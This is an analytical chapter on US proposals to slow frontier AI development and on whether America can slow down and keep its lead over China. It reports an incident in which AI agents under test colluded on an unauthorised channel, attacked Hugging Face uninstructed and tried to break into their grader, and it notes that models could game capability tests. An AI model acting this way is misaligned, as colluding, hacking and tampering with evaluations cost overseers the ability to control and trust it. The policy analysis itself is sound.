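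## Rules that slow AI development within one country

The most detailed proposals for slowing AI in the United States have come from the companies that build it. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for pacing, and the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Amodei proposed legislation eleven weeks later. Congress had passed no new law in the meantime, so most of these rules exist only as proposals or voluntary promises.

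A rule can restrict the laboratories that build better models, the employers who replace workers with AI, or both. Nearly all the American proposals target the laboratories.

### Amodei's two essays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing AI development. One is that AI has been doing more of the work of building its successors since about the summer of 2026, so safety research could fall behind. The other is a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

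In July 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face without instructions to do so while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI was scoring them. The attack did little damage, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. This is a bold forecast, but milder incidents at other companies, including Anthropic, show that the problem is not limited to OpenAI.

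Amodei's plan has three steps. First, AI companies would let evaluators work inside them, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

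In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable. According to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026), he outlines a five-part federal law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Two members of Congress have proposed a moratorium on new data centres.

| Instrument | Trigger | Who decides | What the company must do |
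|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A frontier model enters training or internal use | The company | Assess the dangers and disclose serious incidents |
| Outside tests and audits | A company plans to train or release a frontier model | A federal agency or a licensed auditor | Pass, or hold the model back |
| Embedded evaluators | None, since they are always present | Nobody, since they observe and report | Give them the access an employee has |
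| Speed limit | A company finishes a significantly more capable model | The legislature, which sets the wait | Keep the model out of capability research for 60 to 90 days |
| Capability cap | A model reaches a set threshold | The government, or the companies jointly | Show adequate safeguards before going further |
| Data-centre moratorium | A company plans a new data centre | Congress | Stop building |

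### Risk assessments

California already requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. Its 2025 law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Amodei wants a federal duty that begins each time a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

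The earlier trigger matters because a company can use a model for months before selling it, and the Hugging Face attack happened during an internal test. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic consider their companies' most powerful internal models too dangerous to release. A law that applied only at release would not cover those models.

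An assessment takes some staff time, but it slows a company down only if the company acts on a bad result, and the company has a large financial interest in a good one. METR reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and concluded that it understated how much the company's research had accelerated. Anthropic publicly called for a slower pace weeks later, so even a company that takes the problem seriously can misjudge it.

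Assessments of this kind don't directly help workers, because they test for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. A safe model would pass even if it could do an accountant's job perfectly.

### Outside tests and audits

Amodei called for compulsory tests before he wrote his pacing essays. In June 2026 he wanted them to cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In the November version, either a federal agency or a private auditor with a government licence would do the testing. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) adds that auditors would also stage cyberattacks on the companies to find out how easily a thief could steal a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Theft matters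 because none of the other rules would control a stolen model.

A failed test, unlike a company's own assessment, could stop a project, because the authorities could block both internal training and release. The length of the delay would depend on how quickly the company fixed the fault and how many qualified testers were available.

The science of testing may not yet be mature enough to support so much power. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its June policy framework that frontier AI evaluation is a young discipline and that it was more confident about some of its proposals than others. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argued that the most important duties in a policy blueprint by OpenAI, such as evaluations for severe risks, depend on earlier steps that OpenAI did not spell out. If Congress ordered tests before anyone had agreed on what counts as passing, auditors would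 have to make up the standard as they went, and companies would challenge it in court.

Another weakness emerged at Hugging Face, where some agents under evaluation tried to break into the system that graded them. A good result means less if the model may have tampered with the test or worked out what the testers wanted to see.

Blocking a model's release slows displacement, since employers cannot replace workers with a model they cannot buy. Constantin reports that Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and that some launches slipped as a result. These voluntary pauses delay only the newest models, for reasons unrelated to jobs, and employers can go on automating with the models they already have.

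### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators would stay inside a company and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei wants them to report incidents and check that the company follows its own safety commitments. He compares them to the supervisors who work inside large banks.

Their presence makes other limits enforceable, though it does not slow development by itself. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether a company is observing a waiting period or secretly training a larger model. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of early disclosure can keep two rivals from abandoning a slower pace.

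The public may learn little of what evaluators find inside an AI company, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed. Evaluators could report the withheld details confidentially to a regulator, which could act on them without making trade secrets public. Under a voluntary arrangement, evaluators have nobody with legal powers to report to, and they may hesitate to embarrass a company they hope to evaluate again.

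The comparison with banks offers limited encouragement, because supervision can fail even when public officials have legal authority and work in a field with a century of experience. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had underestimated some of the bank's weaknesses and had not acted forcefully enough on those they did find.

Evaluators in an AI laboratory would learn little about job displacement, because it happens at the laboratory's customers. But they might see which occupations the laboratory is training its next model to perform, which would give a labour ministry some warning.

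### A speed limit on AI that improves AI

Parekh thinks Amodei is the first head of a frontier laboratory to ask for a legal limit on recursive self-improvement. Under the proposed limit, a company that had finished a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days, during which its researchers may use the new model for safety and security work but not for research to make future models more capable.

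Suppose a laboratory's next model requires 12 units of research, and the laboratory completes 1 unit a month with its old model and would complete 2 with its new one. Without a wait, the next model takes 6 months. With a 3-month wait, the laboratory completes 3 units during the wait and the remaining 9 in four and a half months, for a total of seven and a half months. The wait therefore delays the next model by a month and a half, or half the length of the wait. At the same rates, Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by about a week.

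If the new model made research ten times as fast, the next one would take 1.2 months without a wait and 3.9 months with one. The rule therefore has a modest effect while each model is only somewhat better at research than the one before, and a large effect if progress suddenly accelerates. That is a sensible design for guarding against runaway self-improvement, but it would not bring about a general slowdown, because compute would keep growing and human researchers would keep working throughout.

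The rule's effect depends largely on how it defines "significantly more capable". A company could avoid the wait by dividing one large improvement into several small ones. The exemption for safety work is also hard to police, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful for research. An embedded evaluator could notice both kinds of evasion, but only with a clear definition to apply.

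The wait restricts research but not sales. An insurer could replace its claims clerks with a new model while the model's maker was still barred from using it to design the next one. Workers would benefit only later, if the models that threatened their jobs took a few months longer to arrive.

### Caps on how capable a model may be

The last of Amodei's five elements is a set of capability thresholds. If a model reached one and the company's safety and security had not improved to match, the government could block further training or deployment. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something similar in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, with evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. They argue that people might be unable to control an AI far beyond their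 understanding even if its developers had aligned it perfectly.

The two plans differ over who decides. Amodei wants a government with the power to say no, whereas *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman propose that laboratories agree on the limits. An agreement could come sooner than a law, but a company could leave it if it disliked the next limit.

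Any cap needs a measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. For a text of *n* words, where the model gave probability *p* to each word that actually came next, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*)

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four words. A better model that gave each correct word a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Because better models have lower perplexity, a cap on capability would be a minimum perplexity. Models actually predict fragments of words, and companies divide up text differently, so comparisons between companies have to correct for this.

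The measure is attractive because it gives a single number on a continuous scale, and researchers can calculate it for any text without first writing thousands of test questions. Parekh notes that Amodei credited OpenAI for it.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more critical. On 4 December he published the company's own perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Two models that predict text equally well can differ greatly in how well they plan long tasks or use software. He also considers the measure easy to game, because a company that wanted to stay under a cap could make its model predict text badly during a test.

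His third objection is that a limit on perplexity would lead companies to do more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. This can make a model much better at those tasks without improving its prediction of ordinary text, so perplexity would not reflect the improvement. The objection is serious because much of agents' skill comes from this kind of training, and agents were the problem at Hugging Face. A cap would probably have to combine perplexity with tests of practical tasks, which would bring back the difficulties of testing.

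Even a well-measured cap would do little to protect jobs. Altman and Brockman want to limit how far AI surpasses people, but they also consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI. A machine can replace a claims clerk if it does the job acceptably for less money, even if it is no better than the clerk. Most models that could do this would be well below any limit on superintelligence.

### Limits on data centres

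In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill that would stop the construction of new AI data centres until Congress had enacted national safeguards, including protection for workers. This would be a blunter rule, but regulators would not need to measure how capable a model is, and inspectors could easily spot a building site the size of several football pitches.

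A moratorium acts on compute, which companies need both to train models and to run them for customers, so it could slow the displacement of workers as well as frontier research. If compute became scarce, the price of using AI would rise. In the earlier example of ten competing firms, a firm would keep its worker if the cost of the AI rose from 80 to more than 97, an increase of just over a fifth.

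A moratorium on new data centres would take time to have an effect, because existing ones would keep running and better algorithms would get more out of them. If companies gave their own research priority for the scarce compute, customers would pay more while the most advanced models kept improving. The moratorium would then protect some jobs without making the race much safer. Companies could also avoid a national moratorium by building abroad. State moratoriums are even easier to avoid, since a developer can move the project to another state.

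A national moratorium would soon put some electricians and builders out of work, because much of the recent boom in data-centre construction would end with the current projects. They would know whom to blame, while office workers who kept their jobs because AI had become more expensive would probably never know the moratorium had helped them. A moratorium bill would therefore be harder to pass than its simplicity suggests.

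### The White House accord

The Trump administration chose self-regulation. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding" and compared to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The accord's signatories promised four layers of controls and auditing, ranging from each company's internal controls and monitoring to outside evaluators and independent oversight by its board, according to Basu and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), so a company that breaks its promise faces embarrassment but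 no legal penalty.

The accord gives no public authority the power to stop a release. An outside evaluator can warn that a model is dangerous, but the company's managers and board still decide whether to release it. Directors can overrule a chief executive, and a determined board might well do so, but they also answer to shareholders, who lose money when a product is late. The accord also doesn't limit how fast companies can develop AI.

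The participants disagreed about what the accord had achieved. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start", and by November he was arguing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". The text mentions possible future laws or regulations. Outside evaluators are the most useful part of the agreement, because they could give Congress evidence for writing such a law.

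### Objections to the plan

Critics of Amodei's plan first question his motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. It was profitable and preparing to sell shares to the public, and a slower race could preserve its position. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the November essay. Investors did not seem worried by it, although one morning's share price is weak evidence.

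Anthropic can answer that it has made sacrifices of its own. It postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and is moving more than 100 additional staff from other work to safety. Amodei noted that six weeks is a long time when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said that no security incident had forced the delay, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. OpenAI took a similar step with its next model, according to Deutscher.

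Anthropic's lobbying gives more reason for suspicion than its share price. In October 2026 its draft AI bill leaked, and safety advocates complained that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The company promised to revise it, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered the draft stronger than a competing bill in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state legislation.

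In November, Amodei instead wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, and he does not want compliance with AI law to protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees on both points. Whatever the reason for the change, the episode supports Karpf's view that companies should not write the rules. It is not an argument against the rules, which could be useful even if Anthropic profits from them.

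Sacks objects that the plan would entrench the leading companies. He calls this "regulatory capture", where an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. He argues that large laboratories can spread the fixed cost of audits over a few models that earn billions, while firms that make many small, customised models cannot. But Amodei's rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier, and Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly argued for fewer hurdles for smaller companies. A revenue threshold like California's would exempt nearly every start-up.

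VandeHei and Allen mention another reply: small models can be dangerous too, especially those that people can download and strip of their safeguards. The two replies conflict. Exempting small models would answer most of Sacks's point about costs, but it would leave dangerous small models unregulated. Covering them would impose the costs he describes. The exemption makes sense for a law meant to slow development of the most advanced models. Congress would need a separate rule for downloadable models, perhaps one that applies when a model shows a particular dangerous ability, whatever the size of its maker.

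Antitrust law is a more practical obstacle. It forbids competitors to agree to restrict supply, and a pact between OpenAI and Anthropic to delay new models could look like such an agreement. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett, proposed that a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would pause and inform other developers, who would pause related work too. The paper considered versions ranging from a purely voluntary pause to a legal duty, and singled out antitrust law as a problem to solve.

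Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A law requiring every company to observe the same waiting period would largely solve this legal problem, because each company would be obeying the law instead of a deal with its rivals. Congress could also exempt specified safety agreements from antitrust law. Until Congress acts, the legally safest way for a company to slow down is to do so alone, which helps its competitors.

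The plan was also vague at first, because the September essay gave no figure for how slow a safe pace would be. The sequel added the wait of 60 to 90 days, but it remains unclear how much more capable a model must be to count, or what level of security would justify crossing a threshold. Amodei calls the proposals an early outline. Congress often leaves such details to an agency, but here they determine whether a rule delays a model by a week or a year.

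Mowshowitz's deeper worry is that Amodei assumes careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risks small. He also thinks that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing itself. If he is right, a company could comply with all five rules and still build something nobody can control. The disagreement depends on how hard it will be to align AI more capable than people, which no existing test can settle.

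### Rules for the workplace

Employers could displace many workers with the models already on sale. Korinek and colleagues estimate that, as of mid-2026, AI use could still grow tenfold even if every laboratory stopped developing new models. A government whose main concern is displacement therefore needs rules about how employers use AI.

The European Union's AI Act classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk, including software that selects job applicants or manages workers. Suppliers of these systems must control the risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. These requirements were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

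The European Commission proposed the delay because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready, and because it wanted to reduce the regulatory burden on European firms competing with American and Chinese ones. The first reason would have justified some delay in any case. But the second shows that competition can weaken rules even where there is no lead to protect. No European company had a model ahead of the best American or Chinese ones, but the Commission feared that Europe would fall further behind.

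Even once in force, the high-risk duties would slow displacement only slightly. They govern how employers use software to select and supervise workers, so an employer that replaces all its workers may have fewer duties to meet. The human oversight requirement would keep some people employed, but one person may oversee a system that does the work of fifty.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman make a more general case for slow adoption in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). They consider a technology that raises productivity in many industries but may also do serious harm. Society learns about the danger only over time, and an industry that has come to depend on the technology may be unable to stop using it. Under these conditions, it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster as years pass without a disaster.

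They also find that if the harm is large and grows with the technology's power, faster progress can be a reason for slower adoption. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AI would bring an industry a gain of 10 in the first year and a total of 40 in later years, with a 20% chance of irreversible harm worth 80. Adopting it immediately is worth 10 + 40 − 0.2 × 80 = 34. Waiting a year to learn whether it is safe, and adopting it only if it is, is worth 0.8 × 40 = 32, so the industry should go ahead. Now suppose faster progress doubles both the later gain and the possible harm. Adopting immediately is worth 10 + 80 − 0.2 × 160 = 58, while waiting is worth 0.8 × 80 = 64. Waiting is now better because it still gives up only the first year's gain of 10, but the loss it might prevent has doubled.

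In this model, unregulated firms adopt AI too quickly because they ignore part of the harm. One rule for all industries helps but is generally not enough, since some industries can do far more damage than others. A regulator could allow AI early where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, and hold it back longer elsewhere.

The reasoning applies well to job displacement. An insurer that dismisses its claims department loses people who know the work and stops training beginners who might have replaced them. If AI later proved unreliable, the insurer could not rebuild the department in a month. Many of the former clerks would never earn as much again.

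Regulators who slow AI adoption would find it hard to learn how the technology affects workers. Economists have studied its effect on young workers since 2022 and still disagree about how large it is, so a regulator who waited for certainty could wait a long time. Some harms also become visible only once many firms use AI, and a rule that barred everyone from using it would produce no evidence. Gradual adoption would have to start in some industries or regions before others, with researchers tracking what happened to the people who worked there. A country that moved more slowly than its rival could also learn from what happened to the rival's workers.

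## Whether a country can slow down and keep its lead

The main objection to slowing AI development in the United States is that China would catch up. How soon depends on the size of the American lead and on how fast Chinese companies could advance without American models to copy. Most estimates from late 2026 put the lead at four to nine months. With a lead that size, a country could slow down moderately for more than a year before its rival caught up, provided nobody stole its models.

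### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index of capability. Every model at the top of this index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated that China's DeepSeek V4 Pro was about 8 months behind.

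Estimates from the autumn are similar. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, put the lead at about six months in October, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). The writer Dan Wang puts it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap may grow to nine months as Washington tightens export controls and acts against copying.

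America's lead over China in AI can look very different depending on the test. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, which ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best model until June, on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took this as a sign that an American lead of 6 to 12 months might have collapsed. A week later British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covered skills such as turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall and the top American models averaged 76.2%, as Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

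Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October, and how it compared with American models depended on the test. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On Epoch AI's index, an American model had exceeded Kimi K3.1 Pro's score six months earlier, according to a reader's reply to a forum post, *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026). In hacking tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), it performed about as well as an Anthropic model from June (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, AISI, 2026), which implies a gap of four months.

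### Why the estimates differ

Companies release models at irregular intervals, so converting a gap in scores into months depends on the method used. Suppose a Chinese model scores 150 in October, and the best American models scored 148 in January and 153 in April. The United States passed 150 sometime between January and April, so counting from the April model gives a gap that is too short, at six months, and counting from the January model gives one that is too long, at nine. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's results and measure the distance between the lines.

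Estimates of a lead can differ even when they use the same index. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed closed American ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI estimates that the most capable models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate an 8-point gain would take almost seven months. The four-month and seven-month figures are compatible if progress was faster in 2026 than the average since late 2024, as METR's work at Anthropic suggests.

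The gap between the best American and Chinese models is more informative in months than as a percentage. The Stanford AI Index for 2026 put it at 2.7%, which Caixin Global (2026) described as near parity. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, the lowest on record. The Stanford figure comes from user ratings like Arena's, where leading models score around 1,500 points. A 2.7% gap is then about 40 points, so people would prefer the better model's answer about 56% of the time. But the scale's zero point is arbitrary, so adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the percentage without changing the gap in points.

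Public tests, including CAISI's, also leave out unreleased models. Several American laboratories use stronger models internally than the ones they have released, and a security specialist told The Cipher Brief that Chinese developers have unreleased models too. If an American company postpones a release for safety reasons, the measured lead shrinks even though the company's research is as far ahead as before.

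The largest American advantage is in compute. Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times China's capacity, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates nine times. Yet the American lead is only some months, which suggests that Chinese companies use their chips more efficiently, copy a good deal, or both.

### How long a lead would last

Suppose two countries advance at the same speed, and the one behind would need 8 months to reach the leader's current level. If the leader halves its pace, its lead shrinks by half a month each month and runs out after 16 months.

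This assumes that the rival would keep its speed if the leader slowed down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, doubt that. The paper separates what Chinese companies achieve with their own compute, talent and data from what they derive from the United States. Suppose that 40% of the rival's speed comes from copying the leader's newest models. When the leader halves its pace, the rival has half as much new material to copy. This part of its speed falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and its total speed falls from 1 to 0.8. The lead then shrinks by only 0.3 months each month and lasts about 27 months.

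In general, if *L* is the lead, *a* the leader's pace as a share of full speed, and *k* the share of the rival's speed that comes from copying, the lead lasts

*T* = *L* / [(1 − *k*)(1 − *a*)]

| Lead | Leader's pace | Months until the rival draws level, no copying | Same, 40% copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Half | 8 | 13 |
| 6 months | Half | 12 | 20 |
| 8 months | Half | 16 | 27 |
| 8 months | Four-fifths | 40 | 67 |
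| 8 months | Complete stop | 8 | 13 |

The four-fifths row is the closest to an actual proposal. In the earlier example of Amodei's speed limit, a three-month wait stretched six months of research to seven and a half, which is four-fifths of full speed. A leader could keep up that pace for more than three years without losing its lead, even if its rival copied nothing. Halving the pace with a four-month lead is much riskier, because the lead would last only eight months and the leader might need several of them to notice that its rival was closing in.

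No government would want to use up its whole lead. If it kept 3 of the 8 months in reserve, it could develop AI at half pace for 10 months if its rival were not copying its work, or for about 17 months if the rival were.

The 40% is invented, and nobody has measured the real share. Some of what tilmanr and Schaeffer count as derived from the United States would not slow down if American research did. Smuggled chips, for example, would work just as well if Anthropic slowed down, so *k* should include only copying that depends on new American models. A slowdown would also take time to affect copying, because a rival can keep learning from existing models. If the rival kept its full speed for the first six months, the lead in the example would last about 23 months instead of 27.

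The weakest assumption is that the rival's speed stays constant. If the rival built a model that made its research ten times as fast, it could make ten months of ordinary progress in one month and wipe out the entire lead. A leader that slows down therefore has to know how close its rival is to automating research, and the public tests give little information about that.

### How well export controls hold

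Export controls affect the rival's own speed, which is 0.6 in the example. If tighter controls cut it by a quarter, to 0.45, the lead would last 53 months with the leader at half pace. If looser controls let it rise by a quarter, to 0.75, the lead would last 18 months. If the rival's own speed were 0.3, it would move no faster than the slowed leader and would never catch up.

There is good evidence that the controls constrain Chinese laboratories. Wang calls them severely short of compute and thinks China's own chips will need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones. He adds that Beijing is partly responsible for the shortage because it restricts purchases from Nvidia so that companies buy Chinese chips. China has few problems with electricity, having added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, ten times as much as the United States.

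Chinese companies also evade the controls. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, McGuire recounts the White House's allegation that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. A company that rents chips in a third country never has to bring them into China, so this is harder to detect than smuggling. Amodei wants Washington to block both smuggling and renting abroad, and to stop sales of chip-making equipment.

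It is hard to say how much of the lead the controls explain, because Chinese companies also have less money. Alibaba plans to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to Brookings. Scarcity may also have made Chinese engineers more inventive. Osmonbekov's *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (2026) reports that analysts credit greater efficiency, as well as copying, for the narrowing gap. The controls have not stopped China from keeping up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open-weight models trailed closed models in hacking by 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, and by 4 to 7 months by July 2026. The gap has roughly held since.

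### Copying, theft and open weights

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A company sends another company's model hundreds of thousands or millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which saves much of the expense of developing those abilities itself. American laboratories distill their own models to make smaller versions, but their terms forbid others from doing so. Federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models.

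McGuire mentions that Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Claude and writes in a similar style. This suggests that it was distilled from Claude, though a model can also pick up such habits from the many Claude conversations on the internet. According to The Decoder, the hacking results also suggest distillation. A distilled model can match the original on common tests but still fall behind on tasks that the copied answers did not cover.

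In the example, the United States gains more by blocking distillation than by giving China less to copy. If China lost that 40% entirely, its speed would fall to 0.6, and the US lead would last 80 months with the United States at half pace. At full speed, the United States would extend its lead by 0.4 months each month, bringing it to a year after ten months. Anthropic has argued that closing the gaps in export controls and in defenses against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. With these invented numbers, a 12-month lead could be reached by then, but a 24-month lead would take more than three years unless chip controls slowed China further.

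McGuire thinks the United States probably cannot stop distillation completely. He would rather deny Chinese companies the compute they need for the rest of the training process and for running their models. He points out that Kimi K3 needs advanced chips in data centres, nearly all of them American, so China's dependence on American technology has grown.

Theft is a greater threat to the lead than distillation because it can happen all at once. A spy who copied the weights of the best American model would erase the lead whether or not the model's developer had slowed down. Parrack, of the research organisation Forethought, considers the lead "functionally illusory" while laboratories cannot protect themselves against a hostile state. He argues that slowing down would give them time to improve their security.

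Open-weight releases let competitors obtain a model without stealing it. Any American company that publishes a strong model also gives it to Chinese competitors, and the Chinese company Moonshot likewise publishes its best models. If a Chinese open-weight model overtook the American ones, American laboratories could download and study it the same day. That makes a lost lead easier to recover, though a Chinese company with a real lead might well stop publishing, or Beijing might make it stop.

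### The case that the advantage is compute

Parrack focuses on compute, whereas others measure the lead in months. In his version of pacing, laboratories might cap the compute they use for research while continuing to sell and use AI. He thinks the United States could do this and keep its lead because its main advantage is compute, which it would still have if research slowed.

He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Extra compute lets a laboratory run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, but these interfere with or duplicate each other, so research would be only about 1.9 times as fast. That is close to the square root of 3.5, in line with the simple rule in Cotra's calculation. A laboratory with this advantage could match its rival's research speed with under a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety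 and security.

Compute also determines how much AI a country can put to work. Parrack estimates that if China used half its compute for research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left as China for everything else. If China's total compute is 1 unit and the United States has 9, they would have 0.5 and 8.5 units left. This assumes that one American company matches the Chinese effort. If three did so separately, the ratio would still be 15.

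The argument is weaker if China pools its compute in one project while American companies keep theirs separate, because the American advantage would be smaller than the gap between the national totals. It also depends on export controls lasting for years. Spare compute, unlike a lead in months, helps only if a government can get companies to use it for safety, or to switch it back to research quickly when a rival approaches. Parrack's case is persuasive for a slowdown that someone can reverse at short notice, but less so for a fixed legal limit that Congress would need months to repeal.

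### The argument in Washington

The Trump administration and the Republican leadership in Congress oppose a slowdown. Trump replied in September that America was leading and should stay ahead, and in his first weeks in office he had described AI safeguards as a threat to American technological leadership. Vice President Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that a moratorium would cost the country its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more moderate, wanting laboratories to answer for what they create but also thinking it important to stay ahead.

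Johnson and Bessent's concern about losing to China has some basis. American law cannot slow a Chinese laboratory, estimates of the lead differ by a factor of two, and nobody outside China knows how good its unreleased models are. If a small lead becomes decisive once AI can improve itself, a mistake would be irreversible. These are strong reasons not to stop completely, since an eight-month pause could erase an eight-month lead, but much weaker reasons not to slow to four-fifths of full speed. Neither Johnson nor Bessent distinguished between the two in those remarks.

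Amodei accepts the premise that the lead matters. He told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down too. He proposes combining pacing with strict chip controls, which would slow the rival so that the leader can slow down without losing its lead. Hal Brands makes a related case in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), but adds that Washington would have to make a serious effort to ensure that China showed restraint in return.

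The economist Kenneth Rogoff writes that a permanent race to build ever more powerful AI is "a recipe for disaster" if China can eventually imitate or steal every major American breakthrough (*Kenneth Rogoff warns that the quest for AI dominance is driving governments*). The formula supports him in the extreme case. If all of the rival's speed came from copying, it would always move at the leader's pace, so the lead would stay the same whether the leader slowed down or sped up. If 40% came from copying, a leader that doubled its speed would gain 0.6 months of lead each month, instead of the full month it would gain if the rival copied nothing.

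A lead of a few months can give a country enough time to find and repair flaws in banks and power grids before others have a model that can exploit them. Rogoff therefore goes too far if he means that a lead has no value when others soon catch up. But a country only needs to be ahead to get this benefit, and it can stay ahead without going as fast as possible.

### How Beijing sees the proposal

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Stan (2026) remarks in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry was treating a chief executive's blog post as White House policy. Days later, Johnson and Bessent rejected the slowdown that the ministry had read as American strategy.

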